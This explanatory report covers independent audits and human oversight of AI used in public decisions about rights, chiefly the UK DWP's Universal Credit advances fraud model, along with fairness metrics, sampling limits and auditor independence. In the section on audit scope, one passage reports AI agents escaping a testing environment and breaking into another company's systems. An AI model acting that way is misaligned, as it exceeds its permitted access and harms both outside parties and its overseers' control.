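# Independent audits and human oversight of AI systems used in decisions about people's rights

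## The decisions at issue and the two safeguards

Public bodies in Europe, the United Kingdom and North America use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa, a job interview or a police visit. These decisions affect fundamental rights because they bear on interests the law protects, such as liberty, privacy, equal treatment, social security or a fair hearing. Legislators and regulators most often prescribe two safeguards. One is an independent audit, which is a documented examination of the system against stated criteria and should continue throughout the system's life. The other is human oversight, which in most public offices means that an official checks the system's output before it takes effect. An ordinary, well-documented case from a British benefits office illustrates both.

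### One request for an advance

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they need help with bills before their first payment arrives. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, estimated there were 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the online service's first year and a half. For a time, DWP made every claimant attend an appointment before it paid an advance. Since 2021 it has used a machine-learning model, alongside other controls, to pick out the requests that look most like fraud. DWP described the model in a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, and tested it for unequal treatment in a fairness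 assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

When a claimant asks for an advance, the benefit's computer system passes the details of the claim to the model in real time. The model is a supervised binary classifier, which means that DWP trained it on past requests with known outcomes to sort new ones into high risk and the rest. It returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is low and no other fraud control catches the request, the system approves it automatically and the money usually goes out the same day. If the probability is high, a DWP employee looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. This employee is the reviewer, the person who checks a system's output in an individual case.

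DWP limits what the reviewer knows about how a request was selected. The referral does not include a risk score or show that it came from the model, and DWP mixes in a control group of requests, so the reviewer can infer little from receiving one. Claimants who pass this check typically wait one day longer for their money. Those who do not are refused payment, but they can appeal, as with any other payment decision, and may ask again. Because the reviewer does not know whether the model selected a request, they cannot tell the claimant that it did. DWP's privacy charter tells claimants in general terms that AI may process their data, but it does not tell individual claimants when this has happened.

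The outcome is then fed back into the model. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) showed the process as a circle, and DWP confirms that the model's target variable comes from the outcomes of past requests. A refused request is not necessarily fraudulent, so if reviewers tend to refuse a certain kind of honest request, a retrained model may learn to treat that kind as fraudulent and send them more of it.

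### Wrongly flagged and wrongly passed

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a person who should have been flagged but wasn't. With advances, a false positive delays the person's payment by a day if the reviewer spots the mistake, and deprives them of the whole advance if the reviewer repeats it. Public funds bear the cost of a false negative.

Because fraud is rare, most flags can be wrong even when the model is good. DWP put benefit fraud at 2.2% in a written answer of October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This figure measures money rather than claims, but it gives the order of magnitude. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent requests and 490 honest ones, and misses 40 frauds. About three in four flagged claimants have done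 nothing wrong, although the model has sorted nearly 95% of all requests correctly. In general, with a base rate of fraud *b*, a detection rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Most flags are correct only if *f* is below *sb* / (1 − *b*), which is about 1.6% in this example.

Official figures for a related programme show a similar pattern. In Targeted Case Reviews, DWP staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims that the department considers at risk of being incorrect. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so four out of five were correct. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect these reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.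 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DWP was testing a model to select the claims and said that staff would make all the decisions.

### Why the errors are hard to see

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concentrates on the rights to equality and non-discrimination, to privacy and data protection, and to an effective remedy. A request for an advance involves all of these rights, because the model processes personal data, it may flag some groups more than others, and claimants can hardly contest a selection they never learn about. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) lists other settings in which adverse effects could grow into human rights violations across a whole society, including recruitment, criminal justice, asylum,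 border control and policing.

An official with a wrong idea about people who share an address will misjudge the files in one caseload, and a colleague may well judge them differently. A model with the same fault applies it to every request in the country from the day it goes live. Claimants can't easily notice the fault, because each sees only their own delay or refusal and has nothing to compare it to.

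Secrecy also makes the comparison difficult for outsiders. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes the campaign group's three years of work to establish basic facts, such as that a human caseworker reviews every case. When DWP published its transparency record in December 2025, it withheld 17 fields, by Trendall's count, saying the details could help fraudsters. That is a good reason to hide which features of a claim raise its score, but a weaker one to withhold how often and at what scale DWP uses the algorithm. DWP has disclosed that reviewers rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. Without the number of referrals, nobody outside the department can work out how many honest claimants it delayed to find those 7,000.

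Parliament has also had limited success. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The answer arguably depends on the word "directly", since the advances model refers requests to an employee who then decides.

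### Systems, and the bodies that build and use them

The advances model is a decision-support system, which gives a score, flag, ranking or draft to a person who formally decides. A fully automated system issues the decision itself. DWP's statement that there is "no automated decision making by the model" is accurate for refusals, but requests that no control flags go through automatically. The same process therefore supports a human decision for some claimants and replaces it for others. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a process with a human operator becomes in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias).

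EDPS counts systems that run on fixed, hand-written rules as automated decision-making, along with those that use machine learning. One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax-office income data with what welfare recipients had declared and often turned discrepancies into debt notices without adequate human checks. A wrong notice does the same harm whether the rule behind it was written by hand or learned from data. Legal definitions of AI are narrower. Under the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the Council of Europe contrasts AI with simpler software whose rules come solely from people. A safeguard that applies only to "AI" may therefore miss a simple program that does comparable harm.

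The AI Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. As Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains to businesses, a provider builds or commissions a system, then supplies it to others or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. DWP reports no third-party involvement in the advances model, so it is both provider and deployer. A local authority that buys a screening tool is only a deployer, and may know little about the data behind it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks.

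Responsibilities shift as a system ages, which is why audits refer to a lifecycle. It begins with the decision to build or buy. The Council of Europe lists eight activities:

- planning and design
- data collection and processing
- development
- testing, verification and validation
- supply
- deployment
- operation and monitoring
- retirement

These stages need not follow one another in order, and they may start again when the system or its intended use changes substantially. For example, the July 2025 fairness assessment of DWP's model was part of monitoring, and it resulted in a commitment to retrain the model. Retraining returns the system to the data, development and testing stages, and evidence about the old version does not automatically hold for the new one.

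### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight usually describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", but they use the term loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) found "human in the loop" applied both to a worker who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The paper proposes a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and they can stop or change it. An official who must approve a refusal within two days is therefore in the loop, while one who has two days to veto it is on the loop, even if their screens look similar.

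For the third position, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use "over the loop": the human sets objectives and reviews aggregates. This is close to the "human-in-command" of EU documents, which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes as keeping humans the ultimate authority over the system. Baum and Laux would treat most such work as a delayed or advance form of being on the loop. In a benefits office the positions might look like this:

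| Position | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An official approves or declines each flagged request | The request waits |
| On the loop | A supervisor watches automatic approvals and can stop a payment | The payment goes out |
| Over the loop | A senior manager sets the risk threshold and reads the yearly figures | The system carries on as configured |

*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the whole metaphor, which comes from robotics, where information about the result of an action flows back to the controller. Decision systems generally lack that return path, and an official who approves a refusal may never learn whether it was right. The objection is a good one, and the terms are safest as labels for who can act and when, not for how well the person acts. As Baum and Laux point out, a mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it is pure routine.

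### What a reviewer and an auditor can each see

A reviewer examines one case in detail and can find information that may be missing from the data the model received. For example, thirty claims from the same address may come from a fraud ring or from a hostel, and a reviewer can find out which by opening the file or making a phone call. An auditor who works from totals would not notice an individual claimant's situation.

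The reviewer doesn't see how often the model refers requests from each group. DWP found that the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. Reviewers then refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate (a ratio of 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1). Relative to the number of requests, non-UK nationals therefore also had roughly 2.3 times as many referrals that ended in approval. The imbalance was worse for claimants aged 55 to 65, whom the model referred 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, although their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. Reviewers could have judged every file correctly without suspecting the pattern. DWP saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination overall, but accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups.

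Reviewers also see mainly the requests the system sends them, so they miss its false negatives. DWP deals with this by also sending them a random sample of low-risk requests, which it combines in equal proportions with a random sample of high-risk ones. It rates the model 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud when compared with this mixed sample. An auditor might want to see the calculation, because the ratio should not much exceed 2 if half the comparison sample is high-risk requests. The department presumably reweighted the sample.

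DWP could measure only one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament, quoted by Trendall, that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

The audit also depends on the reviewer's judgment, because DWP counts a referral as correct when the official declines the request. If officials were themselves harsher on foreign claimants, the reassuring 0.97 would hide it. Random checks are a better test. Sweden's social security agency scores hundreds of thousands of benefit applicants, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and a partner newspaper obtained data on one of its models. Random sampling showed that women made no more mistakes in their applications than men, yet the model put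 women at a particular disadvantage.

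## What a lifecycle audit of a deployed system involves

The Swedish comparison of flags with random checks is one of many tests that can go into an audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. An auditor therefore needs something to examine, criteria to judge it by and evidence that another person could check, and must report a conclusion. Without criteria, someone examining a system may learn a lot about it but can't say whether it passed.

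People use the word "audit" loosely. The UK's digital regulators, who work together as the DRCF, apply "algorithmic auditing" to anything from checking governance documents to testing outputs or inspecting a system's inner workings. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the field "muddled and imprecise". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, respond by dividing it in two, using terms from accounting. An "audit" examines outcomes, mostly after launch, and looks for faults. "Assurance" is a more constructive review of outcomes and the processes behind them, carried out at several points in the system's life. They acknowledge that other researchers call this wider review an audit too. So do the public audit offices, whose questions range from why an agency wants a system to how it plans to switch it off.

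### An audit and its neighbours

Organisations often present other kinds of checks as audits. These checks differ from audits mainly in who does them, when, and what they are meant to find out.

| Activity | Who usually does it | When | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The deployer | Before use | What might this system do to people? |
| Conformity assessment | The provider, or in some cases an outside body | Before sale or first use | Does the product meet the legal requirements? |
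| Model evaluation | The developers | Before launch and after retraining | How well does the model predict? |
| Monitoring | The provider and the deployer | Continuously | Has performance changed? |
| Audit | An examiner who did not build the system | At set points in the lifecycle | Does the system, as people use it, meet the stated criteria? |

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of these services. The duty also covers anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure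 are exempt. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if those risks materialise. An auditor who arrives a year later can compare the deployer's predictions with what happened.

A conformity assessment concerns the product. The provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for areas such as risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logging. For some systems, including certain biometric ones, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by an EU member state) makes the assessment. A system that passes can still do harm if a benefits office sets the threshold for a flag too low or uses the system on people unlike those in the training data.

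Model evaluation is even narrower, since it measures how well a model performs on a set of cases. An auditor will want the results, but a model that predicts fraud well may still process data the agency had no right to use.

Monitoring comes closest to an audit because it also deals with the system in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, so an auditor can ask for it. But the provider monitors its own product and decides what to measure. An auditor uses the monitoring data and also checks whether the provider chose the right things to measure. Minkkinen (2022) examines continuous auditing of AI as a possible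 middle way and concludes that it needs further work, including on how to divide the labour between people and machines.

### The audit offices' catalogue

The idea of auditing an AI system from end to end took shape in 2020, when Raji and colleagues published a framework for organisations to audit their own systems. Kim and colleagues identify it as one of the few frameworks that cover the whole process. An internal team can start auditing before launch, whereas outside auditors have tended to start after a system has already harmed people.

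The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK produced a version for government a few months later. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates the first edition of their white paper to 24 November 2020. The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes it in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed white paper on auditing such algorithms in public administration. The offices updated it in 2023, and Brazil's audit office has since joined them. According to the UK National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, the current audit catalogue covers governance and accountability, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation. A helper tool sets out the controls that auditors should expect to find.

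The white paper was about machine learning, which would leave out a scheme like Robodebt. The Dutch Court of Audit's 2021 framework also covers simpler algorithms. It grew out of a public debate. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in INTOSAI Journal, recounts that this debate intensified after a court in The Hague found that SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, breached European law. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, merged the two sets of questions in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* and used it to examine four systems in central government.

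Sources differ on how much technical skill this takes. Beckstrom, who was chief data scientist at the Norwegian office's innovation lab, thinks in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that an auditor doesn't necessarily need highly specialised knowledge, because much of the work resembles any audit of a project. NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* expects auditors to understand common coding languages, use suitable software and know the basics of cloud services. They can both be right about different parts of the job, since a generalist can find out that nobody is responsible for a system but rerunning its tests takes a specialist.

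### Scope, criteria and a map of the decision

The auditor first specifies which version of the system the audit covers, and for which decisions, offices and months. This takes some care because one AI system may consist of several algorithms, and one service may include several AI systems, according to a checklist from the EDPB (2024), the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The auditor asks for the agency's inventory of systems, its published descriptions of them, and the laws, standards and internal targets that apply. Those laws, standards and targets become the audit criteria. They should be written down before anyone looks at the results, since an agency that chooses its fairness measure afterwards can often find one that the system passes.

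An audit can fail by examining only the model. In DWP's process for advances, such an audit would miss the other fraud controls, the employee who refuses the payment, and the appeal. The EDPB's checklist notes that data protection law governs the processing of personal data rather than a technology as such, which is another reason to audit the whole process.

The auditor then maps the path of a case from application to final outcome and marks each point where a person or a program can change the result. To do this, Kim and colleagues identify who fills each of six roles (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the communities affected) and interview them about each stage of the system's life, from the original justification for building it to monitoring. Orange's *Auditing AI* describes a similar mapping stage, where interviews help explain how the developers chose a particular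 dataset or design.

Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed seven people and learned that three successive teams had worked on the tool. One end user wanted concrete information about its downstream effects but had no way to get it. The same person also struggled to answer questions from memory about work done long before. An auditor who comes late to a deployed system will have this problem in nearly every interview, and so needs documents written when the work was done. A step on the map that nobody owns, or an outcome that nobody records, is already an audit finding.

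### Purpose, legal basis and procurement

Beckstrom suggests first asking whether there is a clear goal. The answer should be in the business case and the minutes of the meeting that approved it. The Norwegian auditors also ask whether the agency has documented its legal basis for processing personal data, whether its use of sensitive data fits the purpose for which it collected them, whether it could manage with less data, and whether it has told people about the processing. Where the law requires an impact assessment, the auditor reads it at this point.

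Sometimes a system turns out to have no real purpose. In their other pilot, Kim and colleagues studied a tool that tagged business documents for a large private firm. One of the firm's leaders traced it to an eagerness to show that the business was doing something with AI, and a designer said they had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed it. In a public office, a shift in purpose is more worrying. Suppose a council adopts a model to decide which benefit files to review first, and two years later its staff hold back payment on every file that the model ranks high. The model's accuracy may not have changed, but the legal basis for ordering a queue may not cover suspending someone's income. Testing the first use also reveals little about the second, because a false positive now does much more harm.

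Procurement papers matter most when the council bought the model. For bought systems, the Norwegian framework puts procurement and customisation in the place of design and development. Auditors look in the contract for:

- documentation of the data sources, detailed enough to judge whether they suit the buyer's own population
- the supplier's performance figures
- prompt notice of security and performance problems
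- access to logs, and control over changes
- transfer of knowledge to the buyer's staff
- support for the expected life of the system, or an alternative if the supplier withdraws it

The usual weakness is dependence on outside suppliers. NAO warns that public bodies without the skills to build a model may adopt one without knowing how to maintain it or keep it within the law, and Beckstrom would ask who will maintain it once the consultants leave. A council in this position may forward the auditor's questions about training data to the supplier, and if the contract gives the council no right to a reply, the auditor can't take that step of the audit further. How far an auditor can insist on access depends on the auditor's independence and legal powers.

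### Training data and testing

The auditor asks for a datasheet, which records how a dataset was collected and its intended use, and a model card, which describes how the model performs. Often neither exists. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to regard such documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. The auditor then has to reconstruct the history from code, database queries and interviews.

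After obtaining the training data, the auditor compares the people in it with the people the agency now uses the model on. The model usually works less well for groups that are scarce in the training data. The auditor examines the labels, which are the outcomes the model learned from, with equal care. If the labels record officials' past refusals, as DWP's do, more data of the same kind will not correct a bias in those refusals.

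Beckstrom describes a classic testing mistake, in which developers check a model on the same data they used to build it. The results look better than they should, because the model has fitted the peculiarities of those cases and will do worse on new ones. The auditor therefore checks that the developers kept training and test data apart. Where possible, the auditor also reruns the test, because a result that nobody can reproduce is weak evidence even if it was reported honestly. Well-documented code makes these checks fairly easy.

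Another common weakness is relying on a single favourable measure. The NAO found that developers often concentrate on optimising specific measures of performance and may neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is rare, because if 2% of claims are fraudulent, a program that flags nobody is 98% accurate. The Norwegian auditors ask whether the agency compared its model with alternatives. One sensible alternative would be the existing procedure or a few simple rules.

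A model that doesn't use sex, ethnicity or nationality can still treat groups differently, because other variables can carry the same information. Riksrevisjonen therefore does not accept leaving them out as a sufficient defence, though agencies sometimes offer it. An auditor can run a counterfactual test, for example by changing only a claimant's recorded sex and checking whether the score changes. This helps to show how a difference arises, but it can also miss the effect of related variables. Vocational education is related to sex, so a model could treat women worse through that variable and still give the same score when only the recorded sex changes.

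### Live outcomes by group

Test results are predictions about how a system will behave in use. To see what it has done, the auditor needs logs of its outputs, linked to the final decision in each case and to anything the agency later learned about that case. The auditor also needs enough information about the claimants to compare groups.

Auditors could in principle compare individuals, to check that similar people get similar treatment. ACPR (2026), France's supervisor of banks and insurers, finds this theoretically appealing but very demanding in practice, and gives priority to comparing groups. Riksrevisjonen does the same because it is hard to define when two cases, or two results, are similar. In the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (openresearch.amsterdam), analysts first work out which groups the system might harm and how, then choose a measure that fits the harm, and only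 then compute it.

Take an invented fraud model and two groups of claimants, A and B, in which 2% of claims are fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged (*TP*, true positives) | 80 | 16 |
| Fraudulent and not flagged (*FN*, false negatives) | 20 | 4 |
| Honest and flagged (*FP*, false positives) | 196 | 98 |
| Honest and not flagged (*TN*, true negatives) | 4,704 | 882 |
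| All claimants | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The auditor computes four rates for each group:

- The false positive rate, *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*), is the share of honest claimants whom the model flags. It is 4% in group A and 10% in group B.
- The false negative rate, *FN* / (*FN* + *TP*), is the share of frauds that the model misses. It is 20% in both.
- The precision, *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), is the share of flags that are correct. It is 29% in A and 14% in B.
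- The selection rate, (*TP* + *FP*) / all claimants, is the share whom the model flags for any reason. It is 5.5% in A and 11.4% in B.

Whether the model is fair depends on which rates have to match. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists three common standards. Equal sensitivity requires the model to catch the same share of true cases in each group. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal precision. The invented model meets the first standard but fails the other two. An agency that reported only the first result would be accurate, but it would leave out that honest people in group B are two and a half times as likely to come under suspicion.

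It isn't always possible to satisfy all three. Suppose the model had the same error rates in both groups, with 4% false positives and 20% false negatives, but the fraud rate was 4% in the first group and 2% in the second. Precision would be about 45% in the first group and 29% in the second, because there was more fraud to find in the first. ACPR describes a related conflict between predicting well and not discriminating, since the variables that help to measure risk are often correlated with protected characteristics. An auditor can't settle this by calculation, but can check whether the agency made a choice, gave reasons for it and kept to it. For a fraud flag, there is a strong case for giving priority to the false positive rate, because it measures how often innocent people are flagged.

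The disparate impact ratio is simpler, because it doesn't require anyone to know who was honest. It divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group:

disparate impact ratio = selection rate of group B / selection rate of group A

In the example, this ratio is 11.4% / 5.5%, or about 2.1. DWP's figure of 2.27 for non-UK nationals is the same kind of ratio.

The measure is best known from hiring, where selection is a benefit. A ratio well below 1 means that a group is selected less often, and a rule of thumb from American employment practice treats anything under 0.8 as a warning. A fraud flag is a burden, so here a ratio above 1 is the bad sign for group B, and the matching threshold would be 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. An auditor who applied the hiring rule unchanged would pass a model with a ratio of 2.1, because it is above 0.8, even though the model flags group B about twice as often.

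It also doesn't help to treat not being flagged as a benefit and compare those rates instead. In the example, 88.6% of group B and 94.5% of group A are not flagged, a ratio of 0.94, which triggers no warning. When flags are rare, nearly everyone in both groups avoids them, so this ratio can hide a large difference in how often each group is flagged. The report should therefore give the selection rates, name the reference group and state whether selection helps or harms.

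A high ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove discrimination, since the groups might differ in how often their claims are wrong. To find out, the auditor needs the true outcome for some people whom the model didn't flag. An agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate its precision and selection rates, but not either error rate. If the agency has never checked a random sample of unflagged claims, the audit should record that as a failure in itself.

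### What a random sample can prove

Auditors rarely have time to re-examine every case, so they draw some at random. Suppose an auditor checks 300 automatic approvals and finds no mistakes. The true error rate need not be zero, because luck could produce a clean sample from an imperfect system. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

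(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no errors in *n* random cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is 1% for 300 cases and 6% for 50. If the auditor finds a single error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

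In a service that makes 100,000 decisions a year, an error rate just under 1% means almost 1,000 wrong decisions, and a sample of 300 with no errors can't rule that out. The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for any small group within the sample. If 15 of the 300 claimants have a disability, finding no errors among them shows only that the rate for disabled claimants is probably below 18% (the approximation 3/*n* gives 20%, but it is less accurate for small samples). An auditor who cares about that group has to draw a separate sample from it, large enough to give a useful limit.

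Missed fraud is particularly hard to measure this way. In the previous section's example, a model flagged 650 of 10,000 requests and caught 160 frauds. If an auditor checked 300 of the 9,350 unflagged requests and found no fraud, there could still be up to about 93 frauds among the 9,350, which would mean the model missed more than a third of all fraud.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the cases at random and would recognise an error in them. The first assumption fails if the agency selects the files. The second may fail if the checker has only the information the original official had, because a file can look in order when its data are wrong.

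### Changes, complaints and appeals

The system an auditor tests may differ from the one that made last year's decisions. Riksrevisjonen considers AI riskier than ordinary software in the testing and maintenance phases, because the performance of machine-learning models can change over time without anyone intending it. The auditor asks for a dated list of versions, retraining runs and threshold changes, with the name of the person who authorised each one and an assessment of its consequences. The list should also include changes outside the model, such as a new application form or a change in the benefit rules, which can alter the data so much that the old test results no longer apply.

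A change of threshold is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Suppose a manager trying to meet a savings target lowers the score at which a claim needs checking. The number of flags doubles, and most of the new ones fall on honest people, since the claims that looked most like fraud were already above the old threshold. If the change log is empty for that month, or records the new value without a reason or a new test by group, the agency has failed this step, even if the new threshold is defensible.

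Complaints and appeals come from the people affected, so they contain information that the logs lack. Audits often leave these people out. Kim and colleagues interviewed none of them in either pilot, and one official they spoke to doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The auditor therefore reads a sample of complaint files and appeal decisions, and compares the rate of successful appeals between groups and between flagged and unflagged cases. Where the system makes decisions automatically, the Norwegian auditors also ask whether people can demand human intervention and contest a decision.

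One well-documented complaint may be enough to prove that a fault exists, but complaint figures can't show how common it is, because the people who complain are not a random sample. A low number is not reassuring when claimants don't know that a model selected them, as with DWP's advances. The clearest failure is an appeal that changes only the appellant's own case. If the tribunal corrects a decision but the agency leaves the original outcome in its training data, the next version of the model will be trained on the error.

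### Report, follow-up and retirement

For each criterion, a usable report states what the auditor examined, what the auditor found and what should change. Audit offices and researchers often add an overall score. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, rates each requirement low, medium or high, counts these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and gives the result for each ethical principle as a percentage. A system that fully met nine of ten privacy requirements but failed the tenth because it had no legal basis for its processing would score 90%. Riksrevisjonen calls the percentage an "activity level" and accepts that a low or medium rating may be enough for some systems, so the figure is better read as a measure of how much an agency has done than as a judgement on whether it may keep using the system.

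Kim and colleagues rate both process and outcome at each stage on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", then give the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade means the auditors did not have enough access to perform the evaluation. This grade is useful because an audit with few findings might otherwise look like a good result. Access was limited even in their own pilots, where they did not collect either system's data, performance records or documentation. They therefore tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. The six experts they consulted were broadly positive, but came from the researchers' own networks and referrals. It is not yet known whether the method improves systems, and Kim and colleagues propose long-term studies to find out.

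If an audit has an effect, it comes through follow-up. Each recommendation needs an owner and a deadline, and the auditor returns to see what the agency did. Kim and colleagues say the next audit should check whether the organisation carried out the earlier recommendations and, if it didn't, look for what prevented it. The evidence should be a change in the system or its results, because a new policy document does not by itself lower a high false positive rate. Ideally audits would follow every stage of the lifecycle, but where money is short, Kim and colleagues think an audit of the earliest stage may be the most valuable, because a project that should not go ahead is cheapest to stop before it is built.

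The lifecycle also includes retirement, and the Norwegian framework covers decommissioning in its account of how an agency should manage a system. The auditor asks who has the authority to switch the system off, how the office would work without it, how long the agency will keep the data, and what happens if the supplier ends its support. The agency has to delete personal data it no longer needs, but keep records that a claimant may require for a pending appeal. It also has to find copies stored elsewhere, because if an old risk score remains in a case file, officials may keep treating the claimant as suspect long after the model is retired.

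## What makes an audit independent

An agency, a consultancy it hires, or an outsider working without the agency's knowledge could carry out a lifecycle audit of the agency's fraud model. All three might run the same tests, but they differ in what they can see, who can stop them, and what they would lose by reporting a serious fault.

### Inside, hired and outside auditors

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system, usually through an internal audit team. The team can see almost everything, but it answers to the managers who approved the system. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a contract with one of the parties. For example, a council might check a supplier whose tool it has bought, or hire a contractor to check the council's own system. A third-party auditor has no such tie. National audit offices, regulators, academics and journalists can all fill this role.

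Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, note that some people call an audit third-party only if the auditor has no financial relationship with the organisation being audited, while others accept a paid audit if the auditor manages conflicts of interest. On the narrower view, much commercial "third-party" auditing is second-party work. The label is less informative than knowing who pays the auditor, who chose them, who set the scope, who controls the evidence and who may publish the results.

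### Payment, choice and scope

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss these conflicts at length in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They write about the developers of the most advanced AI, and several work for organisations that assess such developers, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But they draw on experience in finance and other industries, and a council that hires a consultancy faces much the same conflicts.

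Suppose a council pays a consultancy a fixed fee for an audit, whatever the result. The consultancy still has a reason to please the council, which will decide next year whether to hire it again. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that separating the fee from the findings is necessary but not enough. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay for audits instead. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of them. National audit offices largely avoid the problem because their money doesn't come from the agency they examine.

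An agency that chooses its own auditor can compare several proposals and pick the one with the mildest tests, without anyone behaving improperly. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to make this harder, and a cooling-off period for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits. Cooling-off periods are hard to apply where few people have the necessary skills, because the best-qualified auditor may have recently worked for the developer.

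A recent case from outside public administration shows why an audit's scope matters. In 2026, autonomous AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Even if the researchers were impartial and all seven answers are correct, the public cannot tell what other questions might have uncovered.

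### Evidence and publication

Auditors also depend on whoever holds the records, which is often the vendor when an agency has bought the system. The Barcelona employment agency examined in *Applied and Filtered* (2026) had no access to its vendor's system. Agencies in this position commonly ask the vendor to describe the product.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors say when nobody checks. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions about how their system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Two researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 FactSheets got full marks for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. Twenty-one contained no performance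 results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. The figures vendors did give were hard to interpret ("90% response accuracy based on internal testing") or concerned something else, such as the time saved in writing reports.

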